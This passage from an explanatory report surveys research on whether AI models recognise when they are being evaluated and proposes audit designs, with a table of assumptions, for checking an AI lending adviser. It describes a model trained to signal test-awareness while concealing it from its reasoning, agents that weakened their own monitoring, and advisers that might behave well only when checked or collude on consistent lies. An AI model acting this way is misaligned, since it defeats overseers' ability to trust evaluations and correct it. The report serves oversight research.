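Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output would go to a real user or to someone scoring it. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one model can fail on another.

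They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. Under standard statistical assumptions, recognizing 80% of audits while mistaking 20% of ordinary cases for audits, as in the bank example, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already at about that level, and newer models have since replaced it.

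These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly. They also found that every model rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models, so some of the apparent recognition of tests may be a reaction to writing style.

Overseers can't rely on models to say when they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned an evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have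 concluded that the newer one was less aware of tests.

Donnelly and colleagues then built a model whose recognition of evaluations they could observe even when its reasoning didn't mention it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to keep adding the sign but stop discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. It added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also added the sign to 14.8% of its answers to real users.

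The model seems to have relied on exam-like cues, so a test made of ordinary loan files might be much harder for it to spot. Its developers couldn't easily have used its internal activity to tell when it had recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, without building the sign's meaning into any of them, and none reliably detected this recognition.

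*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate evaluation prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models it tested, with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, because the two kinds of prompt differ in many ways, and a classifier can use those differences even if the model hasn't identified the prompt as a test.

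It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers added or removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning. In one experiment, this changed how often the model took covert actions. Another found at most small effects on models' answers. None of these studies gave a model something to gain by misdescribing an option that nobody would try. They show that an adviser might be able to tell when somebody is checking, but not that it would use that knowledge to mislead a lender.

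Two accounts from October 2026 are less directly relevant. In one, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks posed by its own models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR broadly agreed with the rating, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it was not confident that the methods in use would reveal a higher risk. The other account, from OpenAI, describes agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them.

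Neither account is about advice. METR's doubts are about catastrophic harm, which is much rarer and harder to test for than a bad forecast, and OpenAI's agents were carrying out tasks instead of recommending actions. But OpenAI's account is a good reason to run the audit lottery and store the advice on systems that the adviser can't change.

A lender could test its adviser by running two kinds of audit at once, some announced to the adviser in advance and others chosen at random after its advice was final. Both would cover the same mix of applicants. If the adviser were right in 90% of the announced cases and 75% of the others, it would be behaving differently when it knew it was being checked. With 400 cases of each kind, the margin of error on the difference would be about four to five percentage points. A small gap would be reassuring about ordinary cases, but it would be little evidence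 against the possibility that the adviser was behaving well only until an unusually valuable opportunity came along.

### What each proposal assumes

The proposals can fail because of what the adviser knows, its goals, or what it can tell about the checks. The table gives each proposal's main assumption about these points. It leaves out ranges that cover every value the missing outcomes could take, which need no such assumptions but are often too wide to support a conclusion.

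| Proposal | The adviser's knowledge | The adviser's aims | Recognizing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the existing record | It has no relevant information that the file leaves out, and neither do officers | It doesn't try to influence which outcomes go missing | It can't predict or steer overrides |
| Randomize who sees the advice | No assumption | No assumption | It behaves the same after the trial as during it |
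| Act against the advice at random | No assumption | No assumption | It can't foresee the draw |
| Scale scores by propensity | It knows enough to forecast well | It wants the payment more than anything it could gain by lying | It may know the odds but can't foresee the draw |
| Give the adviser a share in the result | It knows which option is best | It has no larger interest in another option | Not needed, but it can't tamper with the measured result |
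| Score advisers against each other | All the advisers know the same true chances | They don't collude | Not needed, since the theory lets them predict the decision |
| Train an adviser with no stake | It knows the limits of its evidence | Training gave it no interest in the decision | With hidden forecasts, it can't foresee which will stay hidden |
| Look for contradictions | Its errors lead to conflicting answers | It doesn't keep up a consistent lie | It can't tell which questions belong together |
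| Have a panel judge a sample | It knows little that the panel can't find out | It doesn't try to mislead the panel | It can't foresee which cases the panel will study |
| Score reports against other reports | Its knowledge overlaps with its peers' but has different errors | It doesn't collude | Not needed if every report gets a score |
| Use outside follow-up records | No assumption | It doesn't lie about what the untried option would have changed | Not needed if the records cover every case |

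An overseer who combines proposals gains most when the proposals rest on different assumptions. Looking for contradictions and scoring reports against other reports can both fail if two advisers agree on a consistent lie, so passing both checks is little better than passing one. A lender would expose that lie by approving some refused applicants at random, as long as neither adviser could predict which ones it would choose.
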